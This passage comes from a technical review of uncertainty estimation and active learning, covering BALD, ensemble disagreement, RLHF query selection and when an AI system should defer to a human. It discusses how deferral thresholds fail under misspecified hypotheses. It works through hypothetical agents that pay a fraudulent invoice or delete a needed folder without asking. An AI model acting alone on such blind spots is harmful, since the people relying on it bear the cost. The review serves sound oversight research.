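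They suspected that the shared pretrained model made the members too similar, but didn't test this by pretraining several models. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They trained each small model partway, then split it into copies that saw the remaining data in different orders. The later the split, the less the copies disagreed, and the decline followed a regular curve.

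Ravanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that ensembles of adapters, whose members diverge only after pretraining, have the same weakness. Google DeepMind's 100-head reward model probably has it too, since all its heads use the output of the same backbone. The prior networks in those heads are designed to create disagreement, but they can't show that the backbone's output is missing something.

### Why disagreement shrinks as networks grow

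Averaging predictions can hide disagreement. Suppose each member of a large ensemble holds one of the split learner's two hypotheses, chosen at random. Comparing the members gives an EIG of 0.53 bits. If we instead average the predictions within groups of four and compare the groups, the estimate falls to 0.13 bits. With groups of 16 it falls to 0.03 bits, although no labeller has answered any questions.

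In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) compared 24 image classifiers, first singly and then in larger and larger groups. As the groups grew, the disagreement between them shrank and became a slightly worse guide to which images came from an unfamiliar dataset.

Kirsch suggests that something similar happens inside a single large network. Each layer adds up signals from many units, so a wide network may behave like an ensemble of smaller networks whose predictions have already been averaged. Two wide networks would then agree for the same reason that two large ensembles do. A related theoretical result is that infinitely wide networks, under certain training conditions, all converge to the same predictions whatever their starting weights.

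In Kirsch's experiments on handwritten digits, the networks in an ensemble disagreed less when they were wider, even though their accuracy hardly changed. Kirsch then made ten sub-networks from one wide network by switching off different parts of it, and these disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained wide networks. This is consistent with the hypothesis but, as Kirsch acknowledges, doesn't prove it. The procedure also favoured sub-networks that differed from one another, so it created some of the disagreement itself.

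Disagreement also falls as language models get larger. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared public models of many sizes, along with their own small ones, on predicting text. A tenfold increase in size reduced disagreement by 17% to 37%, depending on the model family.

Whether this is a problem depends on how fast the errors shrink. To find out, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues divided the avoidable error of a typical member into two parts. The first part corresponds to the members' disagreement, and averaging their predictions removes it. The second part remains after averaging because the members share it, so comparing them cannot reveal it. The shared part fell by between 32% and 53% for each tenfold increase in size, faster than the disagreement did.

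Disagreement therefore accounted for a larger share of the error in larger models. This is more encouraging than Kirsch's result, where disagreement shrank while accuracy stayed about the same. The share is uncertain because it depends on how well a perfect predictor could do, which researchers can only estimate. At every model size, BALD does not detect the part of the error that is shared.

### What BALD estimates

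Because BALD misses shared errors, it can correctly estimate how much a network would learn from an answer but still be a poor measure of how wrong the network is. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that researchers use "epistemic uncertainty" for several quantities that can differ.

Their alternative starts from the decision a learner has to make, and defines uncertainty as the loss the learner expects from its best available choice. This is the variance of its beliefs under squared error and their entropy under log loss. Reducible uncertainty is how much this expected loss would fall with more data. BALD equals the fall in predictive entropy that a learner expects from unlimited data only if the learner updates by Bayes' rule and the data would eventually single out one hypothesis, and the actual fall can be very different from the expected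 one.

For example, suppose a learner thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. It gives heads a 75% chance, so its predictive entropy is 0.81 bits, and its BALD score is 0.31 bits. If the coin has two heads, endless tosses will bring the predictive entropy down to zero, a fall of 0.81 bits. If the coin is fair, they will raise it to 1 bit, a rise of 0.19 bits. The BALD score is the correct average fall, counting the rise as negative, but it is half a bit away from the change in either case.

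BALD better predicts how much the next toss alone will reveal about the coin. The true expected gain is 0.08 bits if the coin has two heads and 0.54 bits if it is fair, so BALD is off by 0.23 bits either way. Bickford Smith and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations simple enough for exact calculation. BALD was closer to the short-run gain in knowledge than to the long-run fall in predictive entropy, and both errors shrank as the learner collected data. They don't claim that these results always hold.

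HSIFAUH's rule for deferring uses the gain from the next answer, which is the quantity that BALD estimates better. But BALD still relies on the learner's own forecast of that answer, which is least reliable when the learner has seen little data. Bickford Smith and colleagues conclude that a model's uncertainty isn't enough to show whether to trust it. One also has to compare the model's predictions with outcomes.

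### Language models and agents

Researchers often test language models without ensembles because ensembles take a lot of compute. Instead, they commonly ask one model the same question several times and check whether its answers agree. This fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adds a comparison between a few language models of similar size, and reports that their disagreement reliably identifies answers that are confident but wrong. Separately trained models presumably share fewer errors than copies of one model do.

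Ambiguous questions cause the opposite problem, because a model's answers can vary even when it knows the subject. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that information about whether a question was ambiguous made uncertainty scores better at predicting errors, for every model, dataset and uncertainty measure in the study. However, the method needs training questions already labelled as ambiguous or clear.

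Agents that work through many steps are harder to assess because they can go wrong partway through a task. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) asked agents at every step how likely they were to eventually succeed. In one task, agents looked up articles to answer 300 questions from the HotpotQA collection, with at most six steps per question. In the other, ALFWorld, they did chores in a simulated household, with a limit of 50 steps. The last two columns show the stated chance of success minus the actual success rate of the runs still going, in percentage points.

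| Model and task | Success rate | Gap early in a run | Gap late in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 71.7% | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four agents were badly overconfident late in their runs. A run that is still going near the limit has usually gone wrong, and the agents' confidence didn't fall enough to reflect this. In ALFWorld, a simple formula based only on the number of steps taken predicted success better than the agents did. Gemini was more successful than Qwen on the same questions but also more overconfident, although its late-run figure comes from only 13 observations.

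These numbers measure stated confidence, which mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, so they don't test EIG directly. But they show that a model's stated confidence would be a poor substitute for an estimate of EIG.

### Ranking inputs and setting a threshold

Active learning needs only a good ranking of queries, but a deferral threshold also depends on the size of the estimates. In Kirsch's experiments on handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less with each other on both familiar and unfamiliar images, but their disagreement was a slightly better way to distinguish the two. A system that ranked images by disagreement would therefore have gained a little from the wider networks, while one with a fixed threshold would have asked less often.

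The opposite happened when Lin and colleagues corrected the Llama agent's stated confidence. They replaced each level of confidence with a success rate fitted to other runs, never mapping a higher confidence to a lower rate. The original ranking was worse than chance. In randomly chosen pairs of moments, one from a successful run and one from a failed run, the agent was more confident in the successful run only 29% of the time. The correction couldn't reverse this order, so it gave almost the same forecast everywhere. Its calibration error was zero to three decimal places, but no threshold could have separated successful runs from failed ones.

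A correction can also hide errors that cancel out in the average. For Qwen on HotpotQA, the same method reduced the average calibration error from 12.5 to 2.8 percentage points but left the overconfidence late in a run almost unchanged. A system that used the corrected confidence estimates to decide when to ask a human would still have asked too rarely near the end, when its runs were most likely to be failing.

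The ranking is most reliable when separate training or prior networks let the ensemble's members differ, and when the members make mostly different mistakes. It is less reliable for reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, where disagreement explains little of the error. For these models, a high estimate is still a reason to ask a human, but a low one is only weak evidence that the network is right.

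The absolute size of the estimate is less reliable, because it depends on the number of ensemble members, how much training they share and how large the networks are. Suppose a system asks a human when the estimated EIG is above 0.1 bits, and the estimate for a certain kind of query is 0.15 bits. If its developers switch to a model ten times larger and disagreement falls by 37%, the estimate drops to 0.095 bits and the system stops asking about those queries. Some reduction is reasonable, because a larger model makes fewer errors, but the developers can't tell from the estimate alone whether it fell by the right amount.

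Developers can set a threshold more safely by collecting human answers to a random sample of queries and checking how often the system is wrong at each level of estimated EIG. They would need to repeat this for every new model and, for an agent, at several stages of a task. The error rates they find apply only to queries like those in the sample. Ovadia and colleagues' results suggest that the threshold would become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, where a system most needs to know when to ask.

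## Does choosing questions this way save human labels?

Choosing questions by expected information gain sometimes saves more than half of the human labels, but it can also do worse than choosing questions at random. To measure the saving, researchers train one learner on selected questions and another on random ones, then compare how many labels each needs to reach the same performance. The result depends heavily on the task and on what the learner will do with the labels.

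### Digits, games and robots

Gal and colleagues' 2017 experiments with dropout produced one of the clearest savings. Their network learned to read handwritten digits, starting with 20 labelled images and requesting ten more at a time from a dataset that already contained the right labels. It needed 835 labels to reach a 5% error rate with random selection, but 335 with BALD. Picking the images with the highest predictive entropy took 355, and picking those whose most likely label had the lowest probability took 295. Few handwritten digits are ambiguous, so almost all of the network's uncertainty was epistemic, and EIG had little advantage over cruder measures.

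Saving labels proved harder when the questions were about preferences. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips was better. They chose the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most. In tests with simulated labels, this rule led to worse performance than random selection on some tasks.

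Such a rule can go wrong by asking questions that people can't answer. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, give the example of an autonomous car that asks whether its owner would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. Neither the car nor the owner can predict the answer. An older rule called volume removal favours such questions because it looks for ones whose possible answers are equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question showing a person the same clip twice is optimal under that rule, even though its EIG is zero.

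In simulations of four tasks, the system learned preferences faster when it chose questions by information gain than by volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues then had 15 people answer questions about two simulated tasks and 12 people answer questions about a physical robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier, and in the simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. The study had no random baseline, so it doesn't show how many labels information gain saves compared with choosing questions at random.

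In the same study, the robot subtracts a penalty from each question's EIG and stops asking when the result is negative for every question. If the penalty is the same for every question, this is HSIFAUH's threshold rule with the penalty in place of ε.

Shin and colleagues compared information gain with random selection on 16 simulated tasks. A program answered each query by choosing the clip with the higher true reward. They also tested disagreement, measured as the share of reward models that rated one clip higher multiplied by the share that rated the other higher. An uninformative reward worked fairly well on 11 of the tasks, so the other five are a better test. In the table, a score of 100 matches training on the true reward, and 0 matches random behaviour. The averages are calculated from the five scores.

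| Task | Random queries | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| Running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |
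| Average | 87.1 | 97.5 | 102.3 | 71.9 | 69.4 |

The source of the uncertainty estimate mattered more than the formula. With either formula, ensembles did better than random queries on average, and dropout did worse. Ensembles with information gain have the highest average only because of the kitchen task. Without that task, their average falls to 88.2, slightly below the 89.0 for random queries. Shin and colleagues write that ensemble disagreement beat random queries on all five tasks, but in their results it did worse on merging traffic. Each score averages only three runs, so small differences mean little.

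The program's answers also contained no noise. EIG's main advantage over disagreement is that it avoids questions with nearly random answers. If half of the reward models give clip A a 51% chance of being preferred and half give it 49%, their votes split evenly and disagreement is at its maximum, but the EIG is only 0.0003 bits. Asking a real labeller that question would probably be a waste, but a noiseless program would still give a useful answer.

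If poor uncertainty estimates are the obstacle, better ones should save more labels. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) let a reward network's weights vary in only a few directions, so updating the belief distribution after each answer and drawing many networks from it take little compute. On simulated control tasks, their method used labels at least as efficiently as four common alternatives, including ensembles and dropout.

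### Preferences between texts

Early results for language models were discouraging. Gleave and Irving found that ensemble disagreement was only weakly related to error, and that using disagreement to choose which summaries to compare was no better than choosing them at random.

In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) traced part of the problem to redundancy, because choosing pairs by estimated epistemic uncertainty kept producing similar ones. Their rule also favours prompts unlike those already labelled. On two existing datasets of human preferences, it needed 33% to 68% fewer labels.

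Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, used a reward model to simulate the labeller. Their best rule was double Thompson sampling, which draws two reward models from the belief distribution and asks the labeller to compare the response that each scores highest. It did better than choosing the pair with the most uncertain answer. Double Thompson sampling uses its labels on responses that might be the best, so it learns less about how bad the poor ones are. The labels trained only a separate reward model, and the language model stayed fixed.

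### Fewer than 20,000 labels in place of 200,000

*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, by the same group at Google DeepMind, trained the language model as well. It reports the largest saving so far, and compares four methods:

| Method | Model that writes the responses | Pair shown to the labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original model throughout | Random |
| Periodic | A model retrained after every 25,600 answers | Random |
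| Online | A model updated after every 64 answers | Random pair from 16 responses |
| Online with uncertainty | A model updated after every 64 answers | The pair with the most uncertain preference |

Asghari and colleagues scored each method by its win rate, the average probability that the simulated labeller preferred the trained model's response to the original model's. The method that used uncertainty needed fewer than 20,000 answers to match the win rate of offline training with 200,000.

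This tenfold saving comes from several changes combined. In online training, the labeller judges responses from the current model instead of an earlier version. The online methods also add a small positive constant to the training signal, because without it their performance eventually collapsed. Only the difference between the last two rows measures the benefit of choosing pairs by uncertainty. The reward models in those rows also have different output layers, but Asghari and colleagues report that the larger layer didn't help the other methods.

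They conclude that online training and uncertainty each bring enormous gains, but they report a tenfold saving only for the two together. Online training with random pairs already did much better than offline training, so uncertainty accounts for only part of that saving.

Their examples suggest where that part comes from. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. Among pairs of the 16 responses, the preference was least uncertain between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most uncertain between "positive" and "Neutral." A random pair may well consist of two responses that mean the same thing, and labeling such a pair teaches the reward model almost nothing about sentiment.

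Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold saving, with one million answers doing the work of one billion. This is an extrapolation. The offline method received 200,000 answers in the experiment, and a billion is 5,000 times as many. They fitted each method's win rate after $n$ answers with the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\,(n/a)^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. A larger $b$ means that the remaining losses shrink faster. For the saving to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 answers to 1,000-fold at one million, $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for the uncertainty-guided method as for offline training. If it were only 1.5 times as large, the saving at one million answers would be about 70-fold. If the two were equal, it would stay at tenfold. The projection therefore depends on small differences in slope continuing far beyond the data.

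### Information or contrast?

In that experiment, uncertain pairs made good training data. *ActiveUltraFeedback* reached a different result when it compared rules for choosing pairs for a dataset. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 language models of different sizes wrote responses, and each rule determined which responses to judge. The labeller was another language model, Qwen 3 235B.

Melikidze and colleagues trained the same eight-billion-parameter model on each dataset in two ways. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, and they separately turned the model into a reward model. The table shows how much its average score on four general benchmarks improved from 0.506, and how much its score on a benchmark for reward models improved from 0.290.

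| Rule | Pair it looks for | Responses judged per prompt | Gain after DPO | Gain as reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | Widest range of preference probabilities | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that might be best | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMin | The judge's best and worst | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
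| DeltaQwen | A large model's response and a small model's | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| DRTS | One probably good, one probably bad | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible gap in quality | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues count a difference as significant if it is at least 0.008 for DPO or 0.02 for reward models. By that standard, InfoMax was clearly worse than random selection for DPO, and its lead of 0.019 for reward models fell just short of significance. The team's own two rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, beat random selection on both measures. DPO gave better results with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules than with 60,000 random pairs.

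InfoMax is a poor approximation of EIG, so a more accurate estimate might have done better. But the success of the other rules suggests a problem with using information as the goal. DPO makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, so it benefits from examples in which one response is good and the other is clearly worse. The labeller's choice between such responses tends to be predictable, so their EIG is low. If a learner is 98% sure which response the labeller will prefer, the EIG is at most 0.14 bits.

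DeltaQwen is the extreme case because it asks the labeller nothing. It always pairs responses from the same two models and assumes that the larger model's response is better. It still had the best average after DPO, so most of the improvement must have come from the contrast between the responses rather than from a judge's feedback. But the same data produced by far the worst reward model, which suggests that a system needs more varied comparisons to learn what people prefer in general.

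DeltaUCB keeps some interest in uncertainty. If $r$ is a response's estimated reward and σ is the ensemble's standard deviation, it picks the pair with the highest

$$(r_A - r_B) + \beta\,(\sigma_A + \sigma_B),$$

where β is a constant. A pair can score well because its quality gap is large or because the gap is uncertain and might be large. This mixture produced the best reward model in the comparison.

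In a theoretical paper, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) also question whether reducing overall uncertainty is the right target, but they favour a different kind of pair. They want a reward model to get the direction of every preference right. Suppose a learner estimates one pair's score difference as 5, give or take 2, and another's as 0.1, give or take 1. The first estimate is less precise, but its direction is settled. Their practical rule subtracts the size of the estimated difference from the margin of error, which gives −3 for the first pair and 0.9 for the second, so it asks about the second.

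They prove that this can save many labels. Their example has $d$ unrelated kinds of comparison, one of which is nearly a tie, with a true score difference of ε. A rule based only on uncertainty needs a number of labels that grows as $d/\varepsilon^2$, because it collects as many labels for every kind of comparison as the near-tie needs. Their rule needs a number that grows as $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With $d = 100$ and ε = 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

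Zhao and Jun look for near-ties, while Melikidze and colleagues get their best results by looking for large gaps. These findings are compatible if each near-tie needs many answers, since a single answer to one is mostly noise and some datasets have only one answer per prompt. Whether a question is worth asking also depends on how much the answer would help with the task, which EIG does not measure.

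### When random selection is hard to beat

Random selection takes almost no computation and produces a varied sample. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared it with active selection in online DPO, using four language models with up to seven billion parameters. Reward models and models from the GPT-5 family provided the labels. The active rule picked the prompts whose responses had the highest entropy, then the response pairs with the largest difference in the reward implied by the model's own probabilities. Active selection did not consistently improve win rate over random selection, and each round took about 20 times as long.

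This is evidence against selection by entropy more than against EIG. A request for a poem has many good answers, so a model's responses can have high entropy even if the model can predict exactly what people like. Oh and colleagues suggest another reason for the result: responses from the current model are already informative, so choosing among them adds little. But Asghari and colleagues also used the current model's responses, and they report a large gain from choosing by ensemble variance.

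Active selection did help the weakest model, Gemma-2B, by making training more stable. With random pairs, some runs collapsed, and for two of the labellers the model's average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 and 12.4 percentage points. With active selection, the changes were +0.1 and −0.4 points.

*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller gains for language models trained to solve mathematics problems, using labels from an oracle assumed to be always right. One model began with 23.5% accuracy on school-level word problems. After four rounds of labels, it reached 34.6% with random selection, 36.6% with entropy, and 39.4% with a rule that combined entropy with the model's certainty about which response was better. The combined rule passed random selection's final score after three rounds, saving about a quarter of the labels. But on harder competition problems, random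 selection was ahead of every other rule after the first round.

### Questions that a learner cannot learn from

Selection methods can favor questions that look informative but that the model can't learn to answer. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight ways of selecting training examples for networks that answer questions about pictures, using five models and four datasets. A wide variety of these methods failed to beat random selection. They preferred groups of examples that the models couldn't learn, such as questions that required reading text in the picture or knowing facts from outside it. When the researchers removed such examples from the pool, the methods became much more efficient.

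This failure is possible because EIG assumes realizability. A network that can't read has no hypothesis that explains the right answer to a question about a street sign. Its ensemble members guess differently, so the estimated EIG is high, but the labeller's answer doesn't help with the next sign. A designer could check for this problem by measuring whether the ensemble members disagree less about a type of question after the learner has received answers to similar ones.

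Such questions are still worth asking when a system is deciding whether to act alone, but unlike HSIFAUH's questions, they won't become rarer with experience.

*XpertLoop*, a 2026 medical imaging system in which experts correct a network's outlines of organs, selects images by a combination of size and entropy. According to the review *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), this combination reached strong performance in fewer rounds than random selection, but entropy alone could do worse than random selection on some datasets.

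Labeling near-duplicates also wastes labels. This is why ordinary BALD did worse than random selection on Kirsch and colleagues' repeated digits, and why Melo and colleagues had to reward variety.

### Training on an unrepresentative sample

Even when every selected question is useful, the questions aren't a representative sample of the task's cases. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) analyse the resulting bias in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*. For example, if 90% of a system's cases are routine, with an error rate of 2%, and 10% are difficult, with an error rate of 30%, its overall error rate is 4.8%. If active selection draws half of its queries from each group, the error rate among the labelled cases is 16%.

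Weighting each answer can correct this. Routine cases make up 90% of the task but 50% of the sample, so each gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Difficult cases each get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted error rate is then 0.5 × 1.8 × 2% + 0.5 × 0.2 × 30% = 4.8%, which matches the true rate. Farquhar and colleagues derive weights for the harder situation where the learner draws queries one at a time from a finite pool, without replacement.

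The correction works only if every remaining query has some chance of selection. A learner that always picks the query with the highest EIG gives all the others a probability of zero, and weighting cannot correct for cases it never samples. The learner can avoid this problem by drawing queries at random, with higher probabilities for those with higher EIG.

Removing the bias doesn't always improve training. Farquhar and colleagues found that the bias can help neural networks that have little data. A network that overfits makes fewer errors on its training examples than on new ones, while selecting difficult examples pushes the measured error up, so the two biases partly cancel. That may explain why active learning often works without correction. The bias has no such benefit when measuring how reliable a system is, so a separate random sample of labelled cases is safer for that purpose.

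### Labels from models and labels from people

Much of the evidence for language models comes from simulated labellers. Asghari and colleagues trained their simulator on real human feedback and based it on a much larger model than the one they were training, so that its preferences would be too complex for the learner to represent easily. But the simulator draws each answer from the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula the learner uses to predict answers. The learner's assumptions about noise are therefore exactly right, which they wouldn't be for people who get tired or misread a response.

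Unlike people, the judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* also doesn't choose inconsistently between two responses of almost equal quality, because it scores each response separately and prefers the one with the higher average. As with Shin and colleagues' program, EIG can therefore gain little by avoiding noisy questions.

The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that labellers also vary in reliability, so the information in an answer depends on who gives it. Some methods therefore choose the labeller along with the question. An experiment with a single simulated judge can't test this approach.

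The studies with live human labellers are small. Besides the work on robots by Bıyık and colleagues, there is a pilot by Shin and colleagues with six people. Each person answered 100 random queries, and the learner then used ensemble disagreement to select from those answers. The resulting agent scored 122.6 at reaching a goal in the medium maze, compared with 134.6 for training on the true reward. The pilot shows that the method can learn from human answers, but it didn't save the participants any work, because they answered all the queries before the learner made its selection.

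A count of labels can also be a poor measure of that work. *Beyond Labels* (2026) divides the EIG of a question by the time it takes to answer. In a task about the sentiment of words, ranking a set of words gave more information than picking one from the set, and larger sets gave more than smaller ones. Under one model of response times, however, the best question was a choice between two words. *Beyond Labels* had no measurements of human response times, so its results can't show how many hours of human work better questions would save.

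## Where would an exact calculation still choose badly?

A learner that could calculate EIG exactly would still sometimes act alone when it should ask. EIG depends only on the hypotheses the learner considers and the probability it gives to each. It doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do or whether the labeller's answer is right.

### When no hypothesis is true

Suppose a system pays a company's invoices by imitating an accountant. It considers two hypotheses, each with a probability of one half. Under one, the accountant pays invoices below £100 and refuses the rest. Under the other, the limit is £1,000. To allow for slips, each hypothesis gives its predicted action a probability of 99%.

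The hypotheses make different predictions for a £500 invoice, so the EIG is 0.92 bits and the system asks. They make the same prediction for a £50 invoice, so the EIG is zero and the system pays. But the real accountant also checks who sent the invoice, which neither hypothesis includes. If a fraudster sent the £50 invoice, the accountant would refuse it, but the system would pay it without asking.

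HSIFAUH's guarantee doesn't help here, because the learner assigns zero probability to the true policy. More questions about £500 invoices won't help either, because the answers only shift probability between two hypotheses that both ignore the sender.

Learning can even make a good prediction worse. Suppose the human in the coin example really picks heads half the time, while the split learner still considers only 90% and 10%. The learner starts by giving heads a probability of 50%, which is correct. With a threshold of 0.1 bits, it keeps asking until the human has picked one action two more times than the other, which takes four queries on average. It then stops, 98.8% confident in a false hypothesis, and picks the leading action 89% of the time.

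*Gibbs optimal design of experiments* (2023) explains that when every hypothesis is wrong, Bayesian beliefs settle on the one with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. The EIG then falls towards zero, even if that hypothesis is far from the truth.

A learner that chooses its own queries relies on its hypotheses twice, once to pick the query and once to interpret the answer. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) illustrates the effect of a wrong model with a search for two hidden objects that emit a signal. When the model was right, the measurements chosen by EIG clustered around both objects. When some readings were corrupted and the model didn't allow for this, EIG chose measurements in the wrong areas and failed to locate both objects. The paper's alternative method found both by giving suspicious readings less influence on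 the learner's beliefs and on its choice of the next measurement.

Informative queries can also be unrepresentative. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, fit a straight line to answers that follow the curve $y = 1 + 2x - 0.5x^2$. If the noise is the same everywhere, the EIG for a straight line is always highest at one end of the range. If $x$ runs from 0 to 4, the learner makes all its queries at 0 and 4, where the curve has a height of 1. It ends up predicting 1 everywhere, though the curve rises to 3 in the middle. Its mean squared error is 2.13, while the best straight line has an error of 0.36. A learner that chose its queries at random across the range would approach that best line.

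Tang and colleagues divide the error of such a learner into three parts. In this example, 0.36 is the error of the best available hypothesis, 1.78 comes from the gap between that hypothesis and the one the learner reached, and the third part is zero. The third part depends on whether the first two errors shift predictions in the same direction or partly cancel. Their selection rule multiplies EIG by two factors, one favouring queries that resemble the cases in the task and one favouring queries where the errors should cancel. In three simulated tests with wrong models, learners using this rule predicted better than those using EIG or random selection.

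These remedies need some idea of how the model might be wrong. Abdulsamad and colleagues treat the problem as a game against an opponent who can distort the answers up to a fixed total limit and concentrates the distortion on the queries that look most informative. Someone still has to choose the limit. *Optimal experimental design* calls several other approaches at best a partial solution, because they work only if the designer can write down a better model. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) proposes a separate score for experiments that would reveal a failure of the model. A payment system could use a score like that to send the accountant some £50 invoices, which EIG would never select.

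### What the threshold lets through

If the true policy is among the hypotheses, HSIFAUH's guarantee holds, but it mainly limits one kind of mistake. It bounds $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\theta^*}\|\bar p)$, an average over actions weighted by how often the human takes them, so it limits how far the system can neglect what the human would do. Actions the human never takes have zero weight, and the bound limits them only indirectly, because probabilities must sum to one.

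For example, suppose the human always takes a safe action in some situation. The learner gives the true policy a probability of 0.999 and gives the other 0.001 to a hypothesis that predicts a disastrous action with certainty. The EIG of asking is

$$-0.999\ln 0.999 - 0.001\ln 0.001 \approx 0.008 \text{ nats}.$$

With a threshold of 0.01 nats, the system acts alone and has a 0.1% chance of taking the disastrous action. The divergence from the human's policy to the mixture is only 0.001 nats, a tenth of the guaranteed limit. The reverse divergence would be infinite, because the mixture gives some probability to an action the human never takes.

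If the situation arises 1,000 times and the system draws again from its mixture each time, the chance of at least one disaster is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or 63%. Experience doesn't reduce the risk, because the system doesn't update its beliefs on its own actions. The EIG stays at 0.008 nats, so the system never asks.

Cohen's proposal to draw each run of unaided actions together, from a single hypothesis, also changes this calculation.

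| How the system draws its actions | Separate draws in 1,000 steps | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh draw at every step | 1,000 | 63% |
| One hypothesis for each run of ten steps | 100 | 9.5% |
| One hypothesis for all 1,000 steps | 1 | 0.1% |

The expected number of disastrous actions is the same in every row: one. Drawing the actions together concentrates the disasters in the rare runs that follow the wrong hypothesis. This is a great improvement if a disaster is irreversible, since only the first one matters, but it depends on long runs. The middle row assumes that the human intervenes only in other situations, where both hypotheses predict the same action. If the human acted even once in the dangerous situation, their safe choice would rule out the bad hypothesis. If 1,000 copies of the system ran, each with its own draw, the chance of at least one disaster among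 them would return to 63%.

A lower threshold would make the system ask in this case, but the expected information gain from asking about a less likely hypothesis could still fall below it. The threshold would have to be below 0.000015 nats for the system to ask about a disastrous hypothesis with a probability of one in a million. The limit on the number of queries would then be nearly 700 times as high.

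Another remedy is to bound the divergence in the opposite order, as Cohen, Hutter and Nanda did in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022). Their imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it, then asks the human with the remaining probability. If both hypotheses in the example count as plausible, the safe action and the disastrous one each get a probability of zero, so the imitator always asks. This bound means the imitator may miss some things the human would do, but is unlikely to cause events the human would not. The proof still assumes realizability, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda name as one of the main weaknesses of their results.

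### What a mistake would cost

The EIG in that example would still be 0.008 nats if the unlikely action were a poor choice of font. Value of information, by contrast, depends on the consequences. If $U(a)$ is how good the result of action $a$ is, the value of asking is

$$\mathrm{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid y]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)].$$

The first term is the expected result of hearing the answer and then choosing the best action. The second is the expected result of choosing the best action now.

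Suppose a system that tidies a company's files assigns a 99.9% probability to nobody needing a certain folder. Deleting the folder saves £1 of storage if nobody needs it and costs £900 if someone does. If the company has a backup, a wrong deletion costs only £5. The system is also making a chart and assigns equal probabilities to its user preferring blue or green, but choosing the right colour is worth only 2p.

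| Question | EIG (bits) | Expected result without asking | Expected result after asking | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the folder (no backup)? | 0.011 | £0.099 | £0.999 | £0.90 |
| Delete the folder (with a backup)? | 0.011 | £0.994 | £0.999 | £0.005 |
| Blue or green? | 1 | £0.01 | £0.02 | £0.01 |

With an EIG threshold of 0.1 bits, the system would ask only about the colour. If it compared the value of information with a cost of 10p for the user's time, it would ask only about the folder without a backup. The backup doesn't affect the EIG, because it doesn't change the system's beliefs about the folder.

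In 2010, Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, in *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, proposed a rule for asking on this basis, for a robot whose human operator can't watch it all the time. For each possible answer, the robot works out the plan it would then follow and compares it with its present plan, judging both by the beliefs it would have after that answer. Using the same beliefs for both plans matters because an answer can lower the robot's expected reward and still be useful. For example, if the robot learns that every route is slower than it thought, the answer may still help it choose the best one.

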